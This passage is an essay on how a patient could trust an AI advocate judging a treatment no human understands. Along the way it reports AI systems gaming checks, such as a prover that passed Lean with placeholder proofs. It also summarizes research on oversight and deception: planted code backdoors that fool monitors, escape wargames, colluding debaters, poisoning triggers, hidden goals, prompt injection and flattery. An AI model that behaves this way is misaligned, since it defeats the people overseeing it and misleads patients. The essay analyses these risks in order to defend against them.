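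If the advocate used a model anyone can download, the proposer could search for a design that passed on its own copy, without submitting the failures. That is a drawback of the open models that Kapoor and colleagues favour, although openness also helps outsiders to inspect the advocate. Ana's hospital could limit how often a proposer may resubmit a treatment, keep some of the advocate's tests secret and consult a second advocate with a different design.

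### When checking is easier than inventing

Checking an answer can take less ability than finding one. For example, someone who could never find the two large prime factors of a number can easily check proposed factors by multiplying them. An advocate might likewise be able to check a treatment that it could never have invented.

The advocate could also leave most of the work to the proposer by asking for an argument broken into steps small enough to check and refusing the treatment if any step was missing. The proposer, as the more capable party, would then have to make its proposal understandable to the advocate, even though it couldn't make it understandable to Ana.

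How much this helps depends on the claim. The advocate might confirm that a molecule attaches to a particular cell by running a simulation or asking a laboratory to test it. "The treatment has no effect that Ana would mind" is much harder to check, because it covers everything that might happen in her body over several decades. The advocate would have to search for bad effects itself, and a more capable system would be better at finding them. Checking therefore helps most with the promised benefits and listed risks, and least with unlisted effects, which were Ana's main difficulty.

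The proposer could make the search easier by offering a simpler treatment. Suppose the proposer promises twenty more healthy years from the full version, whose mechanism the advocate can only partly check, and five from a simpler version, whose mechanism it can check thoroughly. Ana could sensibly choose the five years, though the proposer might consider this a waste, because she has no way to tell whether the other fifteen come with something she would hate.

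### Who could afford a good advocate

Gwern thinks a guardian angel should cost more than $1,000 a month at mid-2026 prices. His company would sell first to people such as chief executives and researchers, and later offer everyone else cheaper versions. He cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. If that continued and prices fell with it, a system that cost $1,000 a month would cost about $37 a month after three years. But proposers would improve too, so people who waited for the cheaper version would have an older advocate to help them deal with newer proposers.

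Loyalty could also become a luxury. Greenwood suggests that companies could sell agents with contractual duties of loyalty as a premium product, though he would let any customer buy one. This might persuade companies to accept the duties, but it would leave poorer customers with agents that owed them less. Ana could manage with an advocate that was slower or less knowledgeable than a rich patient's, provided it admitted what it couldn't judge, but she couldn't rely on one that served somebody else.

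Kapoor and colleagues want governments to provide affordable computing power and publicly funded models. Medicine has a more direct precedent in American transplant programmes, which must provide every living kidney donor with an independent advocate. A similar rule could require anyone who offers a permanent treatment that no human understands to pay for the patient's advocate, and to pay the same amount whether the patient accepts or refuses.

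Sharing one very capable system among thousands of people might cost less than giving everyone a guardian angel, because much of the work of checking a treatment would be the same for every patient. A cheaper system could talk to Ana about her health and what she values. A mistake by the shared system would affect every patient, so it would be worth paying for a second check by a system from a different maker.

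If the law required an advocate's approval but didn't fund the advocate, people who couldn't afford one would be unable to get the treatment. Ana could lose years of health because of a rule meant to protect her consent.

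## Checking an advocate whose reasoning one cannot follow

Suppose a public programme pays for Ana's advocate, and the advocate can understand the immune treatment. It studies the design and recommends that she accept. Ana cannot follow its reasoning any better than the proposer's, so she needs another reason to believe it.

### The regress

The difficulty builds up in five steps:

1. Ana should rely on the advocate's opinion of the treatment only if she has good reason to think it competent and honest.
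2. Judging the treatment takes concepts that no human has.
3. So no human can follow the advocate's reasoning about the treatment, at least in the parts that matter most.
4. Ana's good reason therefore can't come from following that reasoning, and no other human can follow it for her.
5. If another AI system follows the reasoning and vouches for the advocate, Ana needs good reason to think that system competent and honest too.

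Adding another system to check the one in step 5 would only raise the same question about the new system. Ana may still be able to trust an advocate reasonably, but her trust must eventually rest on something people can check without the missing concepts. Step 3 is also a matter of degree, because the advocate could probably explain much of its reasoning to an immunologist. But that helps little if the treatment's safety depends on the part it can't explain.

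Several things might stop the regress: the advocate's past record, a chain of systems in which each checks the next, an argument between rival advocates, or a proof checkable by a simple program.

### A record of right answers

The hospital could give the advocate 1,000 medical questions whose answers doctors already know. If it got them all right, then by a standard rule of thumb the hospital could be about 95% confident that the advocate's error rate on such questions was below three in 1,000. Nobody would have to follow the advocate's reasoning, just as Goldman's novice can see that an expert's predictions came true without following the expert's reasoning.

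But the figure holds only for questions like those in the test, and no human knows the answer to Ana's question. An honest advocate might not be competent to answer it, and a disloyal one might give bad advice only on questions that nobody could check.

Software that behaves like this is easy to write. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) told language models to sabotage working programs so that each program still passed all its original tests but gave a wrong answer on one input the saboteur had chosen. Other models then read the code and looked for the sabotage. Many of these backdoors were crude enough for a person to notice, but one that GPT-4o inserted fooled all but three of the models that checked it. A disloyal advocate could likewise pass every test and give a wrong answer only on the offer to Ana.

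The hospital could disguise its tests by mixing invented treatments that have hidden flaws with real ones. This would help as long as the advocate couldn't tell them apart. But hospital staff can only plant flaws they understand, so the tests would show how well the advocate catches that kind of flaw. A very capable advocate might also recognise a test because a human could have written it.

If the advocate has correctly predicted thousands of patients' blood results from the biology that the treatment relies on, it very probably understands that biology. This record is much weaker evidence that the advocate will tell Ana the truth about it.

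### A chain of systems

People could instead start by thoroughly checking a fairly simple AI system, then use each system to check a slightly stronger one until they reached one able to judge Ana's treatment. *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008) describes a similar chain, in which a series of "gradually lesser intelligences" would connect people to an AI far beyond their understanding so that they might guide it.

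Armstrong thought that humans are hopeless at predicting the consequences of some decisions but good at judging them once they know what they are. So the powerful system would predict the consequences, and people would say whether they were acceptable. Ana could use this method to weigh healthy years against a risk of deafness, but not to judge an effect that is impossible to describe to her.

The chain is attractive because it passes along a verdict on trustworthiness. Ana can understand "this system has found the next one honest" without knowing any immunology. Armstrong said in a talk abstract that his approach reduced the hard problem of making AI friendly to the somewhat easier problem of trust.

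Chaining would also be slow. LessWrong's *agi chaining* explains that each system could improve on its creator only as far as the creator could still understand it. Whenever people had to start again, they would need to go back to a system simple enough for humans to understand.

Today's AI doesn't offer an obvious first link. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, points out that developers don't fully understand how large language models come to reason and plan. Researchers once decoded a small network that had learned modular arithmetic, the kind people use to add hours on a clock. Its method used Fourier transforms, which describe things in terms of waves and rotations, and the researchers could decode it only because they already knew that mathematics. If a network used concepts that its human inspectors lacked, they might see only numbers.

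If each check in a chain of ten is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. A shorter chain has fewer chances to fail, but each system must then judge one that is further ahead of it in ability.

Engels and colleagues calculated the best compromise. They treated each check as a game between a weaker monitor and a stronger system trying to get past it, and rated both on the Elo scale from chess. If the monitor's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the monitor wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^((H − G)/400)). Players with equal ratings each win half the time, and a monitor rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven.

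These ratings measure skill at one game, so a monitor can be more likely than not to beat a more capable system if the game favours monitors. Suppose, for illustration, that the game gives a monitor a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, and the system to check is 400 points more capable. These cancel out, so a single check succeeds half the time. If a system halfway between them in capability is added, each check covers a gap of 200 points and succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With twenty checks of 20 points each, each check succeeds about 90% of the time, but all twenty succeed only 12% of the time.

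Engels and colleagues had language models play four games, including the backdoor game, and estimated how skill at each rose with general ability. They then calculated the best possible success rate when the top system was 400 points more capable than the first monitor:

| Game | What the monitor had to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after hearing two models argue | 51.7% |
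| Mafia | Find the secret killer in a group by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its fictional developer | 9.4% |

The success rate for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap widened, and a superintelligent proposer might be far more than 400 points ahead. Adding links to the chain didn't always help. When a game favoured the system being monitored even against a monitor of equal ability, a single check seemed to be the best plan, though it would probably fail.

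These numbers aren't forecasts for a real chain. The games were simple, and the models were deceptive only because Engels and colleagues told them to be. They also ran each check separately and multiplied the results, although errors in a real chain might depend on one another. That dependence could help or hurt, but a disloyal system low in Ana's chain would have a strong incentive to approve disloyal successors. An irreversible treatment needs far better odds than any of these games offered.

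### Two advocates who argue before Ana

Ana could also get a second advocate to argue against the first. In the form that AI safety researchers have studied since 2018, a debate goes roughly like this:

1. Someone asks a question with two possible answers, and two equally capable AI systems take one each.
2. They argue for a fixed number of rounds, and each can read what the other has said.
3. Each looks for mistakes in the other's case. When they disagree about a broad claim, they can move to a narrower one that it depends on.
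4. A judge who knows less than either of them decides which is right.

The hope is that defending a falsehood against a capable opponent is harder than exposing it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. One system writes a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function gives the wrong result. The dispute narrows to one step of the function, then to a software library that step uses, and finally to which version of the library is in use. A person can look that up without understanding the rest of the program. An argument over whether Ana's treatment damages hearing might likewise narrow to whether a particular protein sticks to a particular cell in the ear, which a laboratory could test.

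Khan and colleagues (2024) had language models argue about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and it helped more when the researchers optimised the debaters' arguments for persuasiveness. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate helps less when the judge can read the text too, so some of the gain probably came from debaters finding the relevant passage. Ana's problem is different, because she could read the whole design and still not understand it.

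Later experiments tested people without hiding a text from them. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people whether claims about COVID-19 were true. After a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. When a single copy advised them, arguing for the wrong answer about half the time, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

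Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules), and a newer debater, Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, and a single adviser again didn't help. People started below 50% partly because Carro and colleagues ensured that about half of them held a false belief about the subject. Combining several people's answers and giving more weight to confident ones raised accuracy to 65.3%.

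Debate seems to help people much more than a single adviser does. But 57.6% is only a little better than a coin toss, and even Rahman and colleagues' participants were wrong about three times in ten. Ana would want much better odds before accepting something permanent.

Her hospital might prefer the judge to be a weaker AI system that it already trusts. That has worked less reliably. In Carro and colleagues' tests, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small model that anyone can download, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A panel of judges could also go wrong if they were all copies of one model. In panels of seven copies, outnumbered judges with the right answer switched to the majority's answer about twice as often as those with the wrong one. Panels that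 mixed models showed the opposite pattern, so a hospital using a panel should choose judges from different makers.

Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation for the mixed results. They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker models on programming problems and visual puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of it agreed or criticised, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three of the five pairs, the judge did better with the critic than with the proposer alone, mainly because it accepted fewer wrong answers. In those pairs the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two pairs the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to settle the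 matter.

If they are right, debate will help Ana least on the questions where she most needs help. She can find out whether a laboratory ran a test and what the result was. But if her advocates disagree about an effect she has no concept for, she can do little more than summarise what each of them said.

More rounds of debate might not help either. Elasky and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. By contrast, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debates to train a model, reports that an extra turn, in which the first debater answered its critic, helped a weakened judge. But the debater also used that turn to argue in bold type and capital letters and to accuse its opponent, and the judge was easily swayed.

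Debate also depends on the two advocates really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might collude to deceive the judge. Honest debaters can also fail. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater that sincerely believes the wrong answer could argue for it as well as its opponent argues for the right one. If both of Ana's advocates had learned the same mistaken theory of the immune system, they could argue fiercely about the dose without ever mentioning the mistake.

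### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Even an honest and capable opponent may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, called this the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater creates this problem by breaking a fairly easy question into many difficult ones.

Suppose the advocate for the treatment supports it with 500 claims about cells and proteins, all of which have to be true. Its opponent knows that the conclusion is false, and therefore that at least one claim is false, but can't work out which. Ana can't distinguish this opponent from a dishonest one that says there is a mistake somewhere when all 500 claims are true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments.

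Their solution changes who has to find the flaw. One system, the prover, still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but the other, the estimator, only gives each smaller claim a probability. The prover must then pick one of those probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither can find a mistake, the estimator wins. A prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw where nobody can find it, because the estimator can give its claims low probabilities and the prover can't show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

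Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a prover with the right kind of correct argument can always win. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power.

The right kind of argument is a "stable" one, whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its claims. The 500-claim argument isn't stable. If each claim independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, there is about a 61% chance that they all are, but if each has a 99% chance, that falls below 1%. Hardly anyone could say whether a claim about a protein is 99% or 99.9% certain, so an argument that depends on the difference gives little support to its conclusion. A stable argument would rest on several separate lines of evidence, so that a mistake in one wouldn't overturn the conclusion.

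The prover may be unable to find a stable argument for some true conclusions. The method then rejects them, and Ana could lose a good treatment. When the treatment is permanent, it is still better to risk losing a good one than to risk accepting a bad one, as it was with the advocate's veto.

The method still needs a human at the end, so however far the systems break a claim down, they must eventually reach questions that a person can answer reliably. If the claim is about an effect for which humans have no concept, breaking it down may never produce such a question.

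### What being convinced shows

If Ana judges the debate herself, it ends when one side has convinced her. The result is useful only if true arguments convince her more often than false ones do.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which people or AI systems tried to change a stranger's mind, mostly about British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours each on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. The gap remained after another eight hours of coaching, in which the debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

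The AI also persuaded people to give money. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage in changing opinions seems to have come from the amount of information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and human-length messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the listener thought it had "lied or made things up".

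An observation is evidence for a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose a persuasive system could make nine patients in ten feel sure that a treatment was good for them, whether it was or not. Ana's certainty would then be no evidence that the treatment was good for her. Rahman and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem with a single adviser. The adviser persuaded 75% of the people who had started with the wrong answer when it was right, and 51% of those who had started with the right answer when it was wrong. A change of mind was therefore only weak evidence that the adviser was right.

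Being convinced is also different from understanding. If Ana understood the treatment, she could work out what a double dose would do, or notice that a new fact didn't fit. Her advocate could convince her without giving her either ability, and then she could only repeat what it had told her.

Hackenburg and colleagues studied the opinions, mostly political, of paid online volunteers, and people may be harder to persuade when the decision concerns their own bodies. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This suggests that much of Ana's borrowed enthusiasm would wear off during a cooling-off period of several months. It would also make sense to stop the proposer from renewing that enthusiasm every week, and to limit both the proposer and the advocate to short, slow messages.

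### Proofs that a simple program can check

Mathematics is one area where people can already accept a machine's conclusion without following its reasoning or trusting it. Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in a formal language called Lean, and a fairly small program then checks that every step follows from the rules. Persuasion and fatigue don't affect the program, whereas human experts do overlook errors. An early version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper had a mistake in its main theorem, which three of them later found and fixed.

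In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and presented them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web reported that OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. Mathematicians would need a long time to study all the manuscripts, but when a result has a complete Lean proof, they can run the checker and accept the result before anyone understands why it is true.

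People who cannot follow a proof still have to understand what the theorem states. Park describes an earlier OpenAI result that illustrates this. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured an upper limit. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture with advanced number theory. Nine mathematicians checked the argument and rewrote it for human readers. The question takes a minute to explain, so many people can understand what the model showed without being able to follow the proof.

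At least two teams then tried to put the disproof into Lean. One team gave the job to an automated system, but Lean's libraries didn't contain the number theory it needed. The system filled the gap with placeholders, which passed the checker while proving nothing. Another team finished the job by adding the two deepest results it needed as assumptions. Mathematicians have long accepted both, but Lean confirmed only that the disproof works if they are true. The formal statement shows both assumptions, but someone who heard only that the result was "verified in Lean" wouldn't know about them.

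A formal proof stops the regress for the claims it covers. Even a hostile system can't get a false theorem past the proof checker unless the checker has a bug or the rules are inconsistent, and human experts can examine both. Ana doesn't need the proposer to be honest or her advocate to be loyal, but she needs to know exactly what the theorem states, including every definition and assumption, or learn it from somebody she has reason to trust.

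### Could anyone prove that the treatment is good for Ana?

Some useful claims about the treatment would be fairly easy to state exactly. For example, Ana's hospital could ask for a proof that the pump's software never lets it deliver more than five milligrams in a day, whatever its sensors report. The hospital could also ask for a proof that the software won't start the pump until Ana has signed and her advocate has approved. That would stop a proposer from using the software to override her refusal, but not from tampering with the pump or using a different one.

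"The treatment won't damage Ana's hearing" is harder to prove because it is about her body. A proof would need premises about how her cells behave, and it would show only that hearing survives in a mathematical model based on them. If the model left out an important process, the proof would still be valid, but Ana might go deaf. Park notes that a valid proof can rest on false premises or correctly answer a badly specified question. Doctors could test some of the premises, but only through ordinary experiments, with their usual uncertainty.

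To prove that "this treatment is good for Ana", someone would also have to define "good". It might mean at least fifteen more healthy years and none of 400 listed harms. People could read that definition, and the proposer might be able to prove that the treatment meets it in the model. But it leaves out any harm that isn't on the list, which was Ana's worry from the beginning. "Good" might instead mean whatever a model of her preferences predicts she would choose. The theorem would then be about that prediction, and nobody could check whether it was right about an experience Ana can't imagine.

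The proposer could avoid these gaps by writing the definition in its own concepts, so that it covered every effect of the treatment. Lean could check a proof that used this definition too, provided the proposer could express the concepts in Lean's formal language. But neither Ana nor anyone at her hospital could tell whether the definition matched what she means by a good life. The staff could run Lean and confirm that it accepted the proof, but they couldn't explain to her what had been proved.

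## How an advocate is captured and what protects against it

An intermediary is captured when it comes to serve someone other than its client, whether or not it intends to. Everything a hospital learns by testing Ana's advocate could be accurate that day and wrong a year later, after the company running it has found a new source of income or retrained it.

### Capture and error

An advocate is captured if it recommends the immune treatment because its owner earns a fee, even if the treatment suits Ana. If it wrongly recommends the treatment because it misread a blood test, it has made an error. Riedl and Desai make a similar distinction for shopping agents. An "errant tool" does something its user didn't want, like the bot that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs, while the "agentic loyalty problem" arises when an agent favours the company that deployed it. They point out that developers mostly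 train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, none of which amounts to loyalty.

A single recommendation rarely shows whether an advocate is incompetent or captured. A better test is whether its advice would change if somebody else's interests changed while Ana and the treatment stayed the same. The hospital could submit the same treatment twice, once under the name of a company that pays the advocate's owner and once under the name of a company with no ties to the owner. An incompetent advocate would be wrong both times, whereas a captured one would favour the paying company.

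Better technology should reduce an advocate's errors but may not make it less likely to be captured. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of AI platforms that sell both advertising and subscriptions, notes that a more capable assistant can work out more accurately what a shopper needs, which also makes it better at matching her to advertisers.

### Owners with other customers

OpenAI launched advertising in ChatGPT in February 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that the advertising business had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in less than 200 days. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October.

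An advertisement next to an assistant's answer need not affect the answer, but the risk is greater when the owner's income depends on what the assistant recommends. In November, AdExchanger's *OpenAI’s New Shopping Strategy; What Advertisers Are Thankful For* described a change to OpenAI's shopping documentation. OpenAI had previously promised that ChatGPT chose products independently and that no partnership influenced the results. It now promises only that the results are not ads, and then describes how ChatGPT selects them. AdExchanger's "cynical take" is that this leaves room for marketing partnerships. This suspicion is based on the wording, and nobody has shown that partnerships affect the results.

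OpenAI also sells an assistant called dots that can make suggestions and purchases without being asked. In Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant*, a spokesperson said the company wanted to get the assistant right before considering ads, and that it doesn't use information from a person's dot to target them. Analyst Debra Aho Williamson told Digiday that OpenAI should have to disclose the incentives behind any placements it sells.

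Disclosure would help Ana less than she hopes. It made advice worse in the coin-jar experiment, and *Monetizing Intelligence* cites a recent experiment by Qin and colleagues in which labelling a product as advertising lowered people's trust in the AI. Lower trust is an improvement if people trusted the AI too much, but Ana would not know how far to lower hers. It would be safer to ban the advocate's owner from earning any income that depends on her answer, as British regulators did with pension advisers' contingent fees.

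### Instructions the client never sees

A company that deploys a chatbot usually gives it written instructions that the user doesn't see. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and said it would publish the instructions from then on.

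Hidden instructions can also favour a sponsor. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested whether users can defend themselves when a model steers them towards sponsored products. Asking for a table, in a request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words), removed the sponsorship effect in all twelve models tested. Perhaps a table leaves less room for steering because the model has to put prices and features side by side.

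The defence didn't work when the sponsored product was harmful. Ana's situation looks more like those cases than like ordinary shopping, because she is considering a single treatment that might harm her, and a table can't have a column for an effect that has no name. She would do better if the hospital wrote the advocate's instructions itself, published them and recorded every change.

### Loyalties built into the model

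Publishing an advocate's instructions doesn't help if its loyalty to someone else is built into the model. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes selling advertisers influence over a model's internal activity. The method finds the neurons that affect how readily a model recommends a particular brand, then strengthens them by an amount that depends on the auction. Strengthening them more made the brand more prominent in the answers, which the model still worded itself. The paper presents this as a cleaner form of advertising that limits harm to users. But a dishonest owner could secretly use the same kind of control, and reading the advocate's instructions would not reveal it.

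Outsiders may also be able to plant hidden behavior in an advocate. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 doctored documents in the training data were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whatever its size. They tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, small by current standards, and the trigger only made the models write gibberish. A lasting loyalty to one drug company would presumably be harder to plant.

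The best evidence on finding such loyalties comes from an exercise Anthropic described in March 2025. One group trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and four other teams, who didn't know the goal, investigated the model. Three teams could examine the model's internals and its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. Ana's hospital is in the fourth team's position unless its contract gives auditors the access the other three had. The auditors would also need to confirm, after every update, that the model advising patients is the one they examined.

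### Messages from the proposer

The advocate has to read what the proposer sends, and a language model can mistake text in a document for an instruction from its user. Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. In August 2025, Anthropic tested such attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser. They succeeded 23.6% of the time without special defences and 11.2% with them. Developers have since brought these rates down a lot, but a superintelligent proposer would be a much better attacker than Anthropic's testers.

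Gwern doubts that more training will solve the problem, since a chatbot is useful only because text can redirect it. Blocking one attack tends to move the weakness elsewhere, and an attack that works once can be repeated.

His guardian angel might resist forged instructions, but a proposer could also mislead a perfectly loyal advocate with true information. Gwern quotes a passage from *The Return of the King* about Denethor, a ruler who looks into a seeing-stone to learn about his enemy. What he sees is real and often useful, but the enemy chooses what the stone shows him, and it drives him to despair. If the proposer supplied all the data about the immune treatment, every figure could be correct and Ana's advocate could still reach the conclusion the proposer wanted.

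The advocate needs its own sources, such as laboratory tests it has commissioned and data from patients the proposer didn't choose. Its designers could also split it into two parts. The first would read the proposer's messages but have no power to approve anything. It would pass only figures and yes-or-no answers to the second, which would make the decision without seeing the messages. This would make it much harder for the proposer to get an instruction to the part that decides, though a false figure would still get through.

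### Advocates related to the proposer

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an ad in ChatGPT. A customer could then ask ChatGPT for advice about a purchase and discuss it with a seller's agent, with OpenAI hosting both. This may be harmless when the customer is buying a sofa, but not when the decision is about Ana's treatment.

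Two systems can favour each other without any agreement between them. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues made a language model prefer owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too, although the numbers had no visible connection with owls. The transfer generally failed unless both models started from the same original model. A company that used its treatment-designing system to help train an advocate might pass that system's preferences to the advocate through data that looks harmless to any reader.

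Buying from separate developers is only a partial precaution, because the two systems still aren't fully independent. In a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models, Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Different companies train on much of the same text and use similar methods. A proposer could exploit a blind spot shared by every advocate on the market without capturing any of them.

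### Flattery

An advocate might also tell Ana what she wants to hear. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become far too agreeable, and said it had relied too much on users' short-term feedback. Later that year, Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues reported that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, including when users described deceiving someone. People in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more.

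Flattery often serves the advocate's owner, who keeps a satisfied customer, though it can look like excessive loyalty to the user. Erickson argues that companies design conversational agents to prolong use, and that a loyal agent would put the user's interests above engagement even if that briefly annoyed her. Suppose Ana asks about the immune treatment soon after her friend's death and plainly hopes for a yes. A flattering advocate would find reasons to agree with her.

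Developers can reduce the problem by not rewarding a model for answers that users like in the moment. The hospital can also test for it easily by having a nurse put Ana's case to two fresh copies of the advocate, once as a patient who hopes to accept the treatment and once as one who hopes to refuse it. Ana's hopes are relevant to whether she should have the treatment, but they shouldn't change the advocate's estimate of the risk.

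### Changing what the client wants

An owner that can change Ana's wishes doesn't need to make the advocate misrepresent them. Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on dots at OpenAI, told Digiday that his own assistant has learnt what kinds of playground suit his two-year-old and now suggests a family outing every Sunday. After five years, a family's tastes will partly reflect such suggestions, and the suggestions will then look good when judged against a model of those tastes. An owner paid by certain attractions could shift the family's tastes a little each month without the assistant ever recommending something they disliked.

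There is little direct evidence of how strong this effect is. In the persuasion experiments with elite debaters, the AI's effect on opinions mostly faded within ten months, but participants had a single conversation, not years of daily suggestions. Gwern argues that it is acceptable for a personal model's values to drift if they do so too slowly to matter much within a lifetime. That seems right if the drift has no direction, but small steps can add up if someone profits from one direction.

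Ana could update her written statement of what matters to her every year, not only before a reversible trial, and store the copies where the advocate's owner can't alter them. Comparing the copies would then show whether her priorities were moving steadily towards what the owner sells. She might have changed her mind for good reasons, so the statements shouldn't bind her. A rule could also bar the advocate from bringing up permanent treatments unless she asked first.

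### Platforms that shut out the client's agent

Even a perfectly loyal advocate could be useless to Ana if the proposer refused to deal with it. The closest real dispute is over Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and order goods. Amazon sued in November 2025, saying that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts covertly and created security risks. According to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, Perplexity replied that Amazon objected because AI agents "don't have eyeballs" for its advertising.

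Amazon has its own agents, Buy for Me and a shopping chatbot called Rufus, according to PPC Land's *amazon demands perplexity stop ai shopping in comet browser dispute*. In August 2025, Amazon changed its site's instructions to automated visitors to exclude those from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity's assistant to stay out of Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the order on 4 August. The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the US law against hacking (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's own machine. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to click, but those servers never contact Amazon directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is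 a tool and that the person using it is the one who accesses Amazon's computers.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but stresses that it is narrow. The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service. Eric Goldman, the law professor who edits the blog, adds that if the user is the one accessing the site, Amazon might bring claims against its own customers.

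In September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and Amazon turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Amazon said Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords.

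In Amazon's suit against Perplexity, the judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that at least one claim, about actions by Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). On 1 December, the judge cut parts of the amended complaint but allowed claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet decided whether a shop may use its terms of service to exclude a customer's own agent.

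Some of Amazon's complaints are reasonable. Riedl and Desai point out that in the law of agency it matters whether a third party knows it is dealing with someone's representative, so an agent that hides what it is deserves suspicion. But a shop that admits only its own assistant, or those of companies that pay it, can capture the whole setting by controlling which agents customers can use there, without tampering with any particular agent.

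The proposer in Ana's case could do the same by dealing only with advocates on its own list. But it needs Ana's informed consent, which Amazon doesn't need from shoppers. A legislature could declare that consent invalid if the proposer had refused to answer an independent advocate she chose. The proposer could still require the advocate to identify itself and meet ordinary security standards.

### What an approval is worth

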